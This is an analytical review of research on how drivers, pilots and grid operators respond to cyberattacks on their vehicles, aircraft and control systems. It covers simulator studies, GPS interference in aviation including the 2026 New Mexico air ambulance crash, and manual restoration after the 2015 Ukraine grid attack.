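For *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) recruited 38 people for a simulator study at Coventry University, and 37 finished. The simulated car had Level 3 automation and could overtake by itself while the driver did a word search on paper. Payre and colleagues told the drivers that they were ultimately responsible if the system failed and that they could take over at any time. The car never issued a takeover request.

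Each driver made three 12-minute trips, in varying order. On one trip, nothing went wrong. On another, the turn signals failed to come on as the car overtook, and nothing drew attention to the failure. On the remaining trip, a ransom demand for £200 in Bitcoin, with the driver's name at the top, appeared on the car's screen as the car began to overtake. The car drove normally on all three trips.

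Six drivers took over after the silent failure and nine after the ransom demand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody took over on the normal trip. Only one of the six said they had noticed the missing turn signals, so the others may have felt uneasy about the overtaking. The ransom demand did make people warier, as 24 drivers went back to their word search after it, compared with 32 after the silent failure.

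Most drivers did not intervene during the cyberattack, which was reasonable and perhaps the best decision, because the car was still driving properly. Drivers who took over moved the steering wheel more than the automation did, and one of them crashed about four seconds after seeing the ransom demand and taking over. A single crash proves very little, but it illustrates how an attack that affects only a screen could still end in a collision, much as a false cockpit warning can make a crew abandon a good landing.

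Aliebrahimi, in *Evaluating factors that impact situation awareness and takeover responses during cyberattacks*, found a similar reluctance to take over in a simulator study of 20 people in Colorado. This car was at Level 2, and each driver faced four attacks, two on the car and two on road infrastructure. Most drivers noticed the attacks, but only about half took over, and in one of the four attacks nobody did. Drivers were more likely to act when they could tell what was about to happen, for example when the car failed to stop at a stop sign.

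In this study, unlike the Coventry one, the car sometimes was doing something dangerous, so not intervening is harder to defend. Drivers who were more familiar with cybersecurity terms had better situation awareness, and Aliebrahimi suggests that such knowledge helps people cope. That may be right, but the study only measured what people already knew, and someone who keeps up with cybersecurity may also be more alert in a car.

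### How long it takes to respond to a message

*Investigating drivers' responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks* (Ban and Jeon, 2025) measured how quickly drivers responded to signs of an attack. Forty-five people aged 20 to 35 rode in a simulated Level 4 car. A third of them had nothing else to do, a third typed on a laptop, and the rest typed while playing a word game aloud. After about two minutes, the car beeped and showed a message on its screen, such as a changed destination or the wrong owner's name for a phone, and the participants had to press a pedal. They did this six times, with a different message each time.

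In Ban and Jeon's simulation, everyone pressed the pedal. People with no other task took 3.79 seconds on average, those who were typing took 4.57, and those who were typing and talking took 4.62. The extra tasks affected situation awareness much more than reaction time. When Ban and Jeon froze the simulation and asked about the road, people with no other task scored 84 out of 100, and both busy groups scored about 30.

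Even 3.79 seconds is longer than the average in the 2019 meta-analysis, which Ban and Jeon give as 2.15 seconds. They suggest that cyberattacks take longer to understand because they are unfamiliar and ambiguous. Liang and colleagues put the same average at 2.72 seconds, so the gap may be smaller than Ban and Jeon thought. The comparison is doubtful in any case. Each message was about 25 words long, and reading it could easily add a second or two. A pedal press could also mean several things, including braking, confirming a takeover and acknowledging the message. The car kept driving itself, and nobody had to steer it away from danger.

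It made no detectable difference whether a message concerned safety. The drivers may have been unable to tell which messages were serious, as Ban and Jeon suspect, or they may just have learned to press the pedal when they heard a beep. The effect of typing is also less certain than the statistics suggest, because the test of response times treats the 270 pedal presses as if they came from 270 people, when each person supplied six.

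Pedal presses may not show whether drivers are paying attention to the road. Ban and Jeon describe a companion paper on the Coventry experiment, in which some drivers looked at the ransom demand for more than 12 seconds. They also cite a simulator study by He and colleagues, in which attacks that demanded a lot of thought delayed braking and made drivers stray further from their lane. A warning that takes a long time to read could also distract drivers.

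### What training and warnings achieve

In *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* (2022), Parker, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested whether training and warnings help drivers respond to attacks. They divided 32 drivers aged 18 to 26 into four groups of eight. One group had about 10 minutes of training on vehicle cyberattacks and how to respond to them, another got warnings in the car about five seconds after each attack began, a third had both, and the fourth had neither. Ban and Jeon list a related paper on this work as a Level 2 experiment, but the published descriptions don't mention any automated driving, so the participants were probably driving by hand.

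Everyone went through the same events in the same order. They heard a siren with no emergency vehicle in sight, then warning lights came on and the dashboard beeped, and finally the car began changing lanes by itself.

Training made people much more likely to pull over. Under Parker and colleagues' statistical model, training multiplied the odds by an estimated 6.6 or so, and training and warnings together multiplied them by about 52. Both estimates are very imprecise because each group had only eight people, and the uncertainty range for the second runs from about 6 to nearly 500. The direction of the effect is clear enough, but pulling over doesn't always mean that a driver recognised an attack, because drivers should also pull over for a real siren. Some participants pulled over, waited for the siren to stop, drove on, and pulled over again when it restarted.

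Drivers looked at the warnings, but their behavior didn't clearly change. This was a weak test of warnings because two of the three contained no instructions. For the siren and the dashboard lights, the car announced only that comfort and convenience might suffer and that the driver might be distracted. The third warning, given when the car was changing lanes by itself, included instructions to slow down and prepare to pull over.

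*The Effect of Driving Style on Responses to Unexpected Vehicle Cyberattacks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) seems to analyse the same 32 drivers. Those with training slowed down more after an attack and first reacted about 9 seconds sooner. A first reaction could be as little as glancing at a mirror or putting a second hand on the wheel. But when the car changed lanes by itself, the researchers counted only pulling over as a reaction, so reaction times for the different events aren't comparable.

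The study also compared drivers' responses with their personalities. Drivers who admitted to breaking more traffic rules slowed down less after an attack. Drivers who scored high on disinhibition, a part of thrill-seeking, slowed down more, which surprised the researchers because thrill-seekers usually drive less safely. This might mean that such people notice new things more quickly. But the study compared a dozen characteristics and conditions in 32 young people from one town, so a few surprising results are to be expected.

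Later experiments also support training. According to Ban and Jeon's summary of *A simulator study assessing the effectiveness of training and warning systems*, another paper from the Massachusetts group, trained drivers looked around more and braked in good time, while some drivers ignored or misread real-time warnings. Petkac (2026), in the Old Dominion University thesis *Behavioral, System, and Informational Cyberattacks*, improved on the design by giving the comparison group placebo training, which rules out the possibility that drivers did better simply because someone had spent time with them. Drivers who received the real training paid more attention to relevant information during the simulated attacks and controlled the car more steadily.

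### An attack in a real truck

In *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack* (Lanigan, 2025), a team at Colorado State University had 50 people drive a 26,000-pound truck on public roads around Fort Collins, rather than in a simulator. Nineteen of them drove for a living, for example as truckers, bus drivers or firefighters. The truck had no automation to hand back control, so the study tested how people respond to an attack while already driving.

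According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL Driver Identification Dataset* (2025), which holds the recordings, several warning lights came on, the speedometer and rev counter dropped to zero while the truck was still moving, and an alarm beeped continuously. It all ended after a minute, or earlier if the driver pulled over.

Lanigan divided the drivers into three groups. One group knew nothing beforehand, one knew that a cyberattack was possible, and one knew this and had short instructions for dealing with it. Lanigan expected most people in every group to stop, because the dashboard looked alarming and included a red "Stop" light. Among ordinary drivers who knew nothing beforehand, only one in eleven stopped.

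| What drivers knew beforehand | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Professionals who stopped | Average distance driven during the attack: ordinary drivers | Average distance: professionals | Average reaction time, both kinds of driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 11 | 5 of 6 | 828 m | 520 m | 30.3 s |
| An attack was possible | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 674 m | 312 m | 16.1 s |
| An attack was possible, and what to do | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 | 224 m | 254 m | 7.5 s |

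The instructions made the biggest difference. Knowing about the threat alone may have helped a little, but the increase in drivers who stopped could be due to chance. The journal version of the study, *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, concludes that awareness isn't enough and that drivers need clear steps to follow. This seems right, although the result partly shows that people follow instructions they have just received. The drivers heard about the threat shortly before they set off, but a real attack might come years after training.

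Lanigan timed how long people took to lift their foot fully off the accelerator, and recorded the full 60 seconds for anyone who never did. The average of 30.3 seconds could therefore come from a group in which half the people reacted almost at once and the other half never did, so it doesn't show that a typical driver took half a minute to react. These figures also aren't comparable with the 2.72 seconds for ordinary takeovers, where the car explicitly prompts the driver to take over.

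Five of the six professional drivers who had no warning stopped anyway. They may never have trained for a cyberattack, but they probably had a habit of pulling over when a vehicle's instruments failed, and that habit works whatever the cause. Many pilots similarly believe that existing safety procedures already cover attacks. Six people are too few to settle the matter, and stopping a truck at the roadside is a much easier decision than most that pilots face.

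### Passengers in driverless taxis

A passenger in a driverless taxi may have no way to take over, so the practical effect of an attack on them is mostly on whether they feel safe and will ride again. In *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) seated 50 people as front-seat passengers in another simulator in Coventry. Each took three rides of about 10 to 12 minutes: a normal ride, one where the taxi changed its route without explanation, and one where the tablet locked and showed a message demanding payment to continue the trip.

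After each ride, the passengers rated their experience from 1 to 5. Their sense of safety averaged 3.78 on the normal ride, 2.64 when the route changed and 2.29 when the tablet locked. Trust fell from 3.42 to 2.79 and 2.62, and the difference between the two attacks was small enough to be due to chance. Willingness to use the service again was near the middle of the scale even after the normal ride, at 2.98, and fell to 2.21 and 1.92 after the attacks.

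Alam and colleagues argue that companies should count such effects when they assess the risks of a cyberattack, alongside injuries, lost data and cost. The ratings suggest that an attack could harm a taxi service even if nobody was injured, but they don't show what passengers would do. The tablet had an emergency button, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone used it. Four in five participants had a master's degree or a doctorate and nobody was over 60, so they weren't typical taxi passengers.

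The loss of trust may last. Ban and Jeon cite a Level 3 simulator study by Lim and colleagues in which drivers still trusted the car less after a later drive without any attack. Some lasting distrust could be useful if it made drivers watch the road more closely, but harmful if it led them to ignore a genuine takeover request.

### Would an ordinary fault have the same effect?

None of these experiments compared an attack with an identical but accidental fault. The Coventry driving study came close, but a ransom demand is much easier to notice than a missing turn signal, so any difference in how drivers responded could come from that. In the truck study, everyone saw the same failure but was told different things beforehand, which is a better test of whether the idea of an attack matters. That idea alone had no clear effect on whether people stopped. A direct test would give two groups of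 drivers the same failed speedometer and tell only one group that somebody had caused the failure.

How much of the research on ordinary takeovers applies to attacks depends on whether drivers behave differently when they suspect an attack. If they react mainly to what the car does, whatever the cause, then over a hundred existing experiments are relevant. If suspicion makes them, for example, doubt the car's warnings or take over when they shouldn't, those experiments could be misleading.

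The samples are also a problem. The Massachusetts drivers averaged about 20 years old, and Ban and Jeon's about 25. Age may matter less than expected, since Körber and colleagues found that older drivers took over about as fast as younger ones, though Li and colleagues found them slower. Driving experience is a bigger concern, because the professional truck drivers behaved so differently.

In most of the simulator studies, people also went through several attacks in one session, so they probably expected trouble by the second or third. Ban and Jeon describe an experiment by Louw and colleagues in which simulated automation failed silently several times. The first time, drivers stared at the instruments and were slow to look back at the road, but they improved with repetition. A real attack will probably be a driver's first, so results averaged over several attacks probably make drivers look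 better prepared than they are. Simulators may have the opposite effect, because people have less reason to act quickly when they know they can't get hurt.

Different laboratories also use different events, which makes it hard to combine their small samples. The Transportation Research Board's *Investigating Driver Behavior Under Cyberattacks in Connected Vehicle Environments* describes a project that aims to build a shared library of scenarios, using simulators at Morgan State and Clemson universities, so that other researchers can repeat the same experiments. If the library included a version of each event with an innocent cause, researchers could also compare drivers' responses to attacks and to innocent events, a comparison that is missing so far.

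## How do pilots respond when their instruments are attacked?

Many drivers in the attack experiments did nothing, but airline pilots practise a response to almost every cockpit warning. An attacker who can produce a false warning can therefore probably trigger the response. Smith and colleagues at Oxford University and the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse tested this in their 2020 simulator study and also looked at what pilots do when the false warnings keep coming.

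All 30 volunteers were qualified to fly the Airbus A320 or had been within the past few years. The captains had a median of 19 years of commercial flying, and the first officers, the most junior group, had 4.5. Each pilot flew the same half-hour trip four times, once to get used to the controls and then once with each of three attacks. They knew the study was about cyberattacks, but not which systems would go wrong or when. The experimenter interviewed them after each attack.

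### Three false signals

The ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm and calls "pull up" when an aircraft seems to be closing on the ground too fast. The 30 pilots heard this alarm as they came in to land, although nothing was wrong. Twenty abandoned the approach and climbed away, which they described as an automatic choice that followed from procedure. The other ten landed, and seven of them had recognised the alarm as false. On the second approach, 11 of the 20 who had climbed away switched the system off, and eight landed with the alarm sounding. The last pilot climbed away again and then switched it off too.

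The collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, instructs the pilots to climb or descend, which they must do within seconds. They can also set the system to point out traffic without giving instructions, or turn it off. In the simulator, it repeatedly reported aircraft that weren't there. All but one of the pilots followed every instruction while the system was fully on. After following 4.5 instructions on average, 26 pilots lowered the alert level, and 11 of them finished the flight with the system off. Six made extra manoeuvres to avoid the phantom traffic, and two flew back to the airport they had left.

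Four pilots left the system fully on. Three thought the alerts were false but that turning the system down was too risky, and the fourth didn't know the simulator had that option.

The third attack affected the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway at the correct angle. The false beam left the aircraft too high, and no alarm sounded. All thirty pilots noticed a problem. Twenty-six abandoned the first approach, some much later than others, and the other four corrected their height by eye and landed.

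The 26 then found other ways to land. Nine used satellite navigation, and eight kept using the landing system's left-right guidance, which still worked. Six landed by eye, two relied on directions from a controller with radar, and one used an older type of radio beacon. Three of the 26 needed a third approach.

The interviews show how the pilots felt about each attack:

| False signal | Felt the aircraft was less safe | Lost at least some trust in the system | Would do the same in a real aircraft |
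|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | 14 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Collision alerts | 28 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Landing guidance | 19 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The false terrain warning worried the pilots least, probably because climbing away from the ground is safe even when the alarm is wrong. Obeying a false collision alert is riskier, since the sudden climb or descent can injure people standing in the cabin or bring the aircraft closer to real traffic.

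### Why pilots switch off a system that protects them

Most of the pilots who switched a system off had correctly worked out that its warnings were false. They then had to choose between constant distraction and flying without the system's protection. Several said that responding to the collision alerts left them less time for the rest of their work, and they had no checklist for false alerts. One pilot compared the alerts to "crying wolf" because they came so often that a crew might stop believing them but would still have to obey them.

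An example with invented numbers shows why disbelief is reasonable and where it becomes dangerous. Say that one approach in 100,000 really does bring an aircraft too close to the ground, and that the alarm always sounds when this happens. Say that it also sounds by mistake on one approach in 100,000. About half of all alarms are then real:

P(danger given alarm) = (1/100,000) / (1/100,000 + 1/100,000) = 1/2

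A pilot who hears the alarm should normally climb. But if an attacker makes the alarm sound on every approach, the chance that any one alarm is real falls to 1 in 100,000, the same as the chance of real danger on any approach. Switching the system off does almost no harm while the attack lasts, because the alarm gives the pilot no information. The risk comes later, if the attack ends and the system is still off, or if the pilot mistakes a true alarm for another false one.

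Even a 1-in-100,000 chance of danger may be too high to ignore. If a crash is a million times worse than an unnecessary second approach, ignoring the alarm has ten times the expected harm of climbing away. The aircraft has to land eventually, though, so the pilot needs another way to check. Suppose the pilot confirms the aircraft's position by an independent method that misses real danger one time in 1,000. The chance of danger then falls to about 1 in 100 million, and landing is the better choice because its expected harm is a hundredth of that of another approach.

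Most of the pilots who switched off the terrain warning said they were sure enough of their position to do so. Airline procedures commonly let a crew near the airport disregard the alarm if they are certain of their position. False collision alerts are harder to check, because a pilot may not be able to see the other aircraft even if it exists. Some pilots noted that air traffic control couldn't see the reported traffic either, which was good evidence that it wasn't there.

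Smith and colleagues measured distrust only during the flight in which the attack happened, so their study doesn't show how long it would last. None of the 12 pilots who switched off the terrain warning would have trusted it later in that flight. Disbelieving a true warning puts a crew in danger, and a pilot who carried the habit into later flights would be at risk for much longer than one flight.

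### How well the crews coped

All the pilots handled all three attacks without a major incident. Smith and colleagues had expected the false terrain warning to cause more trouble than it did. Most pilots reacted to it promptly and similarly, and all but one had landed or switched it off by the end of the second approach. The false landing beam usually led to one extra approach, after which the pilots avoided it. Both attacks would delay flights and use extra fuel, but their effect faded quickly once the crew understood what was happening.

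The collision alerts were more disruptive because the pilots took longer to identify the problem and disagreed on what to do. Even so, 15 of the 30 settled on the middle setting, which kept the display of nearby traffic but not the instructions to climb or descend. They gave up part of the protection, which may have been a sound decision for some of them.

These results partly support the view, common among pilots, that existing safety procedures take care of attacks. The procedures helped the pilots respond, but were less help in finding out what was wrong. When an ordinary part fails, the aircraft's computers often detect the fault, display it and direct the crew to a checklist. In these attacks, the pilots had to diagnose the problem themselves. Smith and colleagues conclude that it is unrealistic to expect people to fill the gap between safety and security. That seems right for the collision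 alerts, but the pilots managed the other two attacks better than this conclusion suggests.

The simulator was simpler than the ones airlines use. It had generic controls instead of a replica cockpit, and each pilot flew alone, with the experimenter pressing buttons on request. In an airliner, one pilot can fly while the other looks for the problem. Twenty-six of the 30 pilots felt at least somewhat limited by the set-up, mostly for these reasons. Real crews might therefore do better.

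Other features of the study probably made the pilots look better than they would on an ordinary working day. They had responded to notices on pilot forums, and many travelled a long way to take part in a study of cyberattacks, so they were presumably interested in the subject and expecting trouble. They all met the attacks in the same order, so experience of one may have affected how they handled the next. The person who ran the experiment also conducted the interviews, which may have made the pilots more polite about the experiment's value. As in the driving studies, no pilot faced the same false signals believing that an ordinary fault had caused them.

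Smith and colleagues also describe two earlier simulator studies with similar findings. Patrick Gontar and colleagues (2018) found that pilots monitored their instruments less effectively during an attack on ground-based navigation, and that a warning about the attack helped. Jan-Philipp Buch and colleagues (2019) simulated several attacks on navigation and flight management systems in a single flight, and the crews noticed most but not all of them. Unlike a false alarm, an unnoticed attack gives the crew no chance to switch to something else.

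### Satellite navigation in the real world

Airliners find their position largely from satellite signals, such as GPS. Since 2022, interference with these signals has become routine in some parts of the world. Jamming drowns out the signals, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeit ones, so that the aircraft calculates a wrong position or time. According to *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, crews usually notice jamming at once because equipment stops working. Spoofing can take longer to detect, and EASA considers it the greater risk.

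The number of cases depends heavily on how people count them. IATA, the main trade association for airlines, received 36,253 reports of interference from its members between January 2023 and September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, and 10,497 of these concerned spoofing (IATA, 2025). Data recorded automatically on board, which IATA also collects, show about 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022 (Business Today, 2025).

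The recorded rate is more than 70 times the reported one. The periods differ, but growth alone can't explain the gap. Crews probably don't report every short loss, especially on routes where losses are very common, and some losses may have causes other than interference. The reports therefore likely understate how often interference happens and the recordings may overstate it, and neither measures how often anyone was in danger.

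Both sources agree that the problem is growing. IATA (2026) found that reported jamming rose 67 percent between 2023 and 2025 and reported spoofing nearly tripled. *Interference in European Skies* (2025), from the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, cites a count of almost 123,000 affected flights from a report that six European countries prepared for the UN's aviation agency.

### Is anyone aiming at the aircraft?

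People transmit the interfering signals on purpose, which is why IATA calls the interference "deliberate acts", but they may not intend to affect airliners. EASA finds the problem mainly around conflict zones, such as the Black Sea, the Middle East and the Baltic. Todd Humphreys of the Radionavigation Laboratory attributes much of the Russian interference directly to the war with Ukraine, which makes its effect on airliners a side effect. He thinks interference from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad and the Estonian border, is more likely to be offensive. He infers this from where the signals come from, which doesn't establish that civil aircraft are the target.

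Armed forces also interfere with GPS in peacetime. According to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), the American military and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) routinely plan this interference for training and national security. Jamming is sometimes a precaution, because losing GPS is usually better than trusting a false position. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) explains that some tests near White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico involve spoofing, and that the Army jams GPS around the range so that the counterfeit signals don't mislead civil aircraft.

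A crew that loses GPS faces much the same task whatever the cause. But a military running a test can warn pilots beforehand and stop when a controller asks, while an adversary who wants the disruption has no reason to do either.

### False warnings in real cockpits

Modern terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position can set them off. IATA's figures to September 2024 include 8,896 reports that involved these systems, about one for every 5,000 flights. If these were spread evenly, a pilot who made 500 flights a year would meet one about once a decade, but crews who regularly fly through the worst areas must see them far more often and so have the most reason to stop believing the alarm.

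Some crews have obeyed false warnings. EASA reports false "pull up" warnings during cruise, descent, approach and landing, and some pilots responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Most of the simulator pilots also climbed at the first false warning. EASA had already described such climbs in its 2024 revision of the bulletin. Interference has also led to incorrect cockpit map positions and clock times, unexpected turns and diversions to other airports.

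Equipment can remain unreliable after the aircraft has left the affected area, sometimes for the rest of the flight. The crew may not know when the interference has ended or when the equipment has recovered, which makes it harder to decide when to trust a warning again. In the worked example, the danger came from treating a working alarm as if it were still under attack, but a crew can also make the mistake of trusting an alarm too early.

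EASA's advice relies heavily on independent checks. It recommends that crews compare their position with sources that don't use satellites, that countries keep older ground-based radio beacons running, and that controllers be ready to give pilots headings to fly. Before a flight into an affected area, airlines should make sure that backup equipment works without satellite signals, and they should plan fuel for longer approaches. The July 2026 revision added standard phrases for pilots and controllers, so that crews can describe the problem without improvising (EASA, 2026).

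None of this is compulsory. EASA doesn't currently regard the interference as an "unsafe condition", which would justify a mandatory order, but it calls the bulletin interim and may go further. IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, similarly argues that backup systems support safe operations but that governments must still stop the interference. Governments have shown more urgency. In June 2025, 13 EU countries asked the European Commission for immediate action, and EASA and EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, then produced the joint *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026).

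Manufacturers are also working on the aircraft. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase programme that includes logging what goes wrong on board and where. Crews lack an alert that distinguishes jamming from spoofing. The European project JASPER aims to detect suspicious signals and warn pilots in the cockpit, according to *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (Spider's Web, 2026). Gontar and colleagues' result suggests that such a warning could help, and experience with drivers suggests that it will help more if it comes with instructions. It will also have to avoid false alarms of its own.

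### Has interference caused a crash?

By late 2026, no official investigation cited here had attributed a crash to interference with satellite navigation. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, compared with 1.42 the year before and a five-year average of 1.27. The most common were mishaps around take-off and landing, such as tail strikes. Reported spoofing nearly tripled over two years without an obvious rise in accidents. That is somewhat reassuring, but accidents are so rare that a few more would hardly show in these figures, which also exclude aircraft below 5,700 kilograms.

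The crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, which killed 38 people in December 2024, provides little evidence of how crews cope with GPS interference alone, though people sometimes bring it up in discussions of the subject. The aircraft had come under Russian fire, according to *Outstanding Podcast* (2026) from RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS.

The most relevant case is the crash of an air ambulance in New Mexico on 14 May 2026, which killed two pilots and two nurses. IATA's figures would exclude the aircraft, a Beechcraft King Air C90, because it is too light. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the crew's briefing included a notice announcing this. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), from the American accident investigators, describes the crash.

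Around midnight, a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that they were correcting it, had lost GPS and needed a heading. When asked which approach they wanted, the pilot first chose one that relies on GPS, then switched to the airport's landing beam. Three other crews also reported losing GPS, and one had trouble identifying a ground-based beacon and needed more help from the controller. That is only one crew, but it shows that pilots may struggle to use a ground beacon even when one is available.

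At about 00:05, air traffic control asked the military to stop jamming, and within a few minutes the aircraft's position data were back to normal. The crew then reported "a visual on Ruidoso", their destination, and said they could fly the rest by eye, which the controller cleared them to do. At about 00:10, air traffic control told the military it could resume jamming. Five minutes later, the aircraft hit the Capitan Mountains, which lay between it and the airport.

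John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) that losing GPS shouldn't mean losing an aircraft, and asked why a crew that could see the runway would fly into a mountain. His first point is sound, because the crew still had the landing beam and a controller to guide them towards it. They may have hit the mountain because they couldn't see it. There was no moonlight, and the lights of a town or an airport can be visible at night when an unlit mountain isn't. It's also unclear from the crew's words, as the NTSB quotes them, whether they had seen the runway or only the town.

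Other accounts are more definite than the NTSB's. The Radionavigation Laboratory said the preliminary report was the first in which the NTSB had found GPS jamming to be a factor. The Department of the Interior wrote that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, which is a narrower claim than saying it contributed to the crash. Gabe Vasquez, a New Mexico congressman, said after a briefing that military technology "definitely had a role to play in the flight path". But in August the NTSB said it had not yet determined the probable cause "or any contributing factors" (Stars and Stripes, 2026).

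Jamming took away the navigation that the crew had been using, added to their workload and the controller's, and put them on a different route. It is still unknown whether it also led to the decision to continue by eye or to the descent towards the mountains. The preliminary report doesn't mention a terrain warning. EASA lists these warnings among the functions that interference can disable, so it matters whether this aircraft had a terrain warning system and whether it was working. The NTSB expects to finish its final report in 2027.

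## What have attacks on power grids and industrial plants shown?

In two attacks on Ukraine's power grid, the attackers clearly considered the people who would have to restore the power. In December 2015 they damaged the tools used to restore it, and crews restored it by hand. In December 2016 they appear to have tried to make restoring power by hand dangerous, but failed. Jamming satellite signals makes pilots' work harder, but nobody has shown that the jammers care how the pilots cope.

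### Ukraine, December 2015

Dispatchers in an electricity distribution company's control room use computers to watch distant substations and to open or close circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect power lines. On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over this equipment at three regional companies in Ukraine and began opening breakers. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes workers watching helplessly. At one company, operators saw the cursors on their screens moving by themselves, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

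The three attacks on Ukraine's power grid came within half an hour of each other and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to the US government's account, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. Counts of the substations affected range from 27 to more than 50. The figure of 27 was public early on, and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, judged it too low.

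The intruders also made it harder for the companies to recover. They wiped computers, interfered with backup power, and flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls. They also disabled equipment that connected the control rooms to the substations, so dispatchers could not have closed the breakers remotely even if they had got their computers working again. Phil Tonkin, who managed grid protection at the British company National Grid at the time, writes in Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that the attackers understood how to make restoration as difficult as possible.

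The companies' field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand while the control system was still infected. *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, published in January 2016 by the SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, reports that all service was back within three to six hours. The company serving the region around Kyiv took less than three and a half hours to reconnect all 80,000 customers who had lost power.

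Customers were without power for six hours at most, but the companies had degraded control for far longer. More than two months after the attack, they still couldn't operate the substation breakers remotely, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Robert Lee and Tim Conway, two of the lead investigators, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the companies were without automation for almost a year. They think people in the electricity business will appreciate how serious that was. If another fault had occurred during that time, dispatchers would have had less information than usual and depended more on colleagues in the field.

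The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. The American team that travelled to Ukraine interviewed staff at six organisations but, as CISA acknowledges, could not independently review the technical evidence. The interviewees' accounts were consistent, and SANS investigators saw malware samples and some records from the control systems. The investigators had been sceptical at first, because companies often blame hackers for ordinary breakdowns. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

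### Why the crews succeeded

Part of the explanation is that when a grid's control system fails, the breakers stay as they are and electricity keeps flowing. The SANS account mentions many cases in which companies temporarily lost their control systems and no customer noticed. To cause a blackout, the intruders had to open breakers as well as disable computers. They did little damage to the grid itself, so once workers reached a substation, closing the breakers again was fairly simple.

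Running the substations by hand also required manual controls and people who knew how to use them. E&E News reported in July 2016 that the substations still had such controls from Soviet times. Lee and Conway credit the operators, who "still knew how to run things manually" and had dealt with lightning strikes and broken equipment before. Ordinary faults had presumably given them the kind of practice that Bainbridge feared reliable automation would take away.

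These Ukrainian companies were partly automated, which may explain both the blackout and the quick recovery. E-ISAC points out that they made interesting targets because someone could open breakers at many of their substations remotely. A company with no remote control would have been much harder to black out from a distance, but one that had only remote control would have been much harder to restore. Because this was one event, nobody can tell how much the recovery depended on the old switches, the people who knew how to use them, or the modest size of the area.

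Lee and Conway object to calling the six-hour restoration a defensive success, and they have a point, because the crews were making up for an earlier failure elsewhere in the organisation. The intruders had been inside the companies' networks for months. According to *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's study of Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, all the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months before the blackout, and none had reported it or acted on it.

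The operators also faced a problem that lightning doesn't cause, which Lee and Conway put as a question: "What do we do if someone else is controlling the system?" A crew that closes a breaker after a storm can expect it to stay closed, but during an attack the crew first has to make sure that nobody can open it again from outside. Switching the substations to manual mode probably prevented that in 2015, but it also locked out the companies' own dispatchers.

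The attack did very little harm nationally. Maschmeyer calculates that it affected less than 1 percent of Ukraine's population and about 0.015 percent of one day's electricity consumption, and judges its strategic value negligible. E-ISAC also rates the effect on the national power system as low, but adds that the affected companies would probably call it high or critical. Both assessments mostly concern the blackout, and Maschmeyer's figures don't account for the months of manual work afterwards.

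### Could a more automated utility do the same?

The SANS investigators praised the Ukrainian staff but warned that utilities more reliant on automation "may not be able to restore large portions of their ...". README's *Documents reveal depth of anxiety over possible Russian cyberattacks on U.S. grid* reports that American officials also worried that large companies had automated so much that they could not go back to manual operation in an emergency.

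Some people in the industry were more confident. E&E News quoted Tom Fanning, then head of the American utility Southern Company, as saying, "The electric power industry could be run manually. We used to do it." But the people who used to do it may have retired. A security specialist interviewed by FCW (2016), an American magazine on government technology, said that the skills for running older, non-digital systems had become less common as the grid was automated.

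Size matters as well as skill. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one scattered across several states. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly the difference grows. If a company has S substations to visit and C crews, and each visit takes v hours including the drive, then the restoration time is about

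T = (S / C) × v

A small company with 50 substations, 25 crews and visits of an hour and a half needs 3 hours to restore power by hand. A larger one with 600 substations, 60 crews and visits of two and a half hours needs 25. If only half of the larger company's crews have ever operated a substation by hand, and the others can't do it alone, the time doubles to 50 hours. In practice, a company would start with the substations that serve hospitals and the most people, and it could borrow crews from neighbouring companies unless the same attack had hit them too.

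Restoring power still depended on people, but attackers could automate their work. Lee and Conway say that the 2015 attack took about 20 people, and that by 2016 the group behind it had turned much of that work into software that ran in under a minute.

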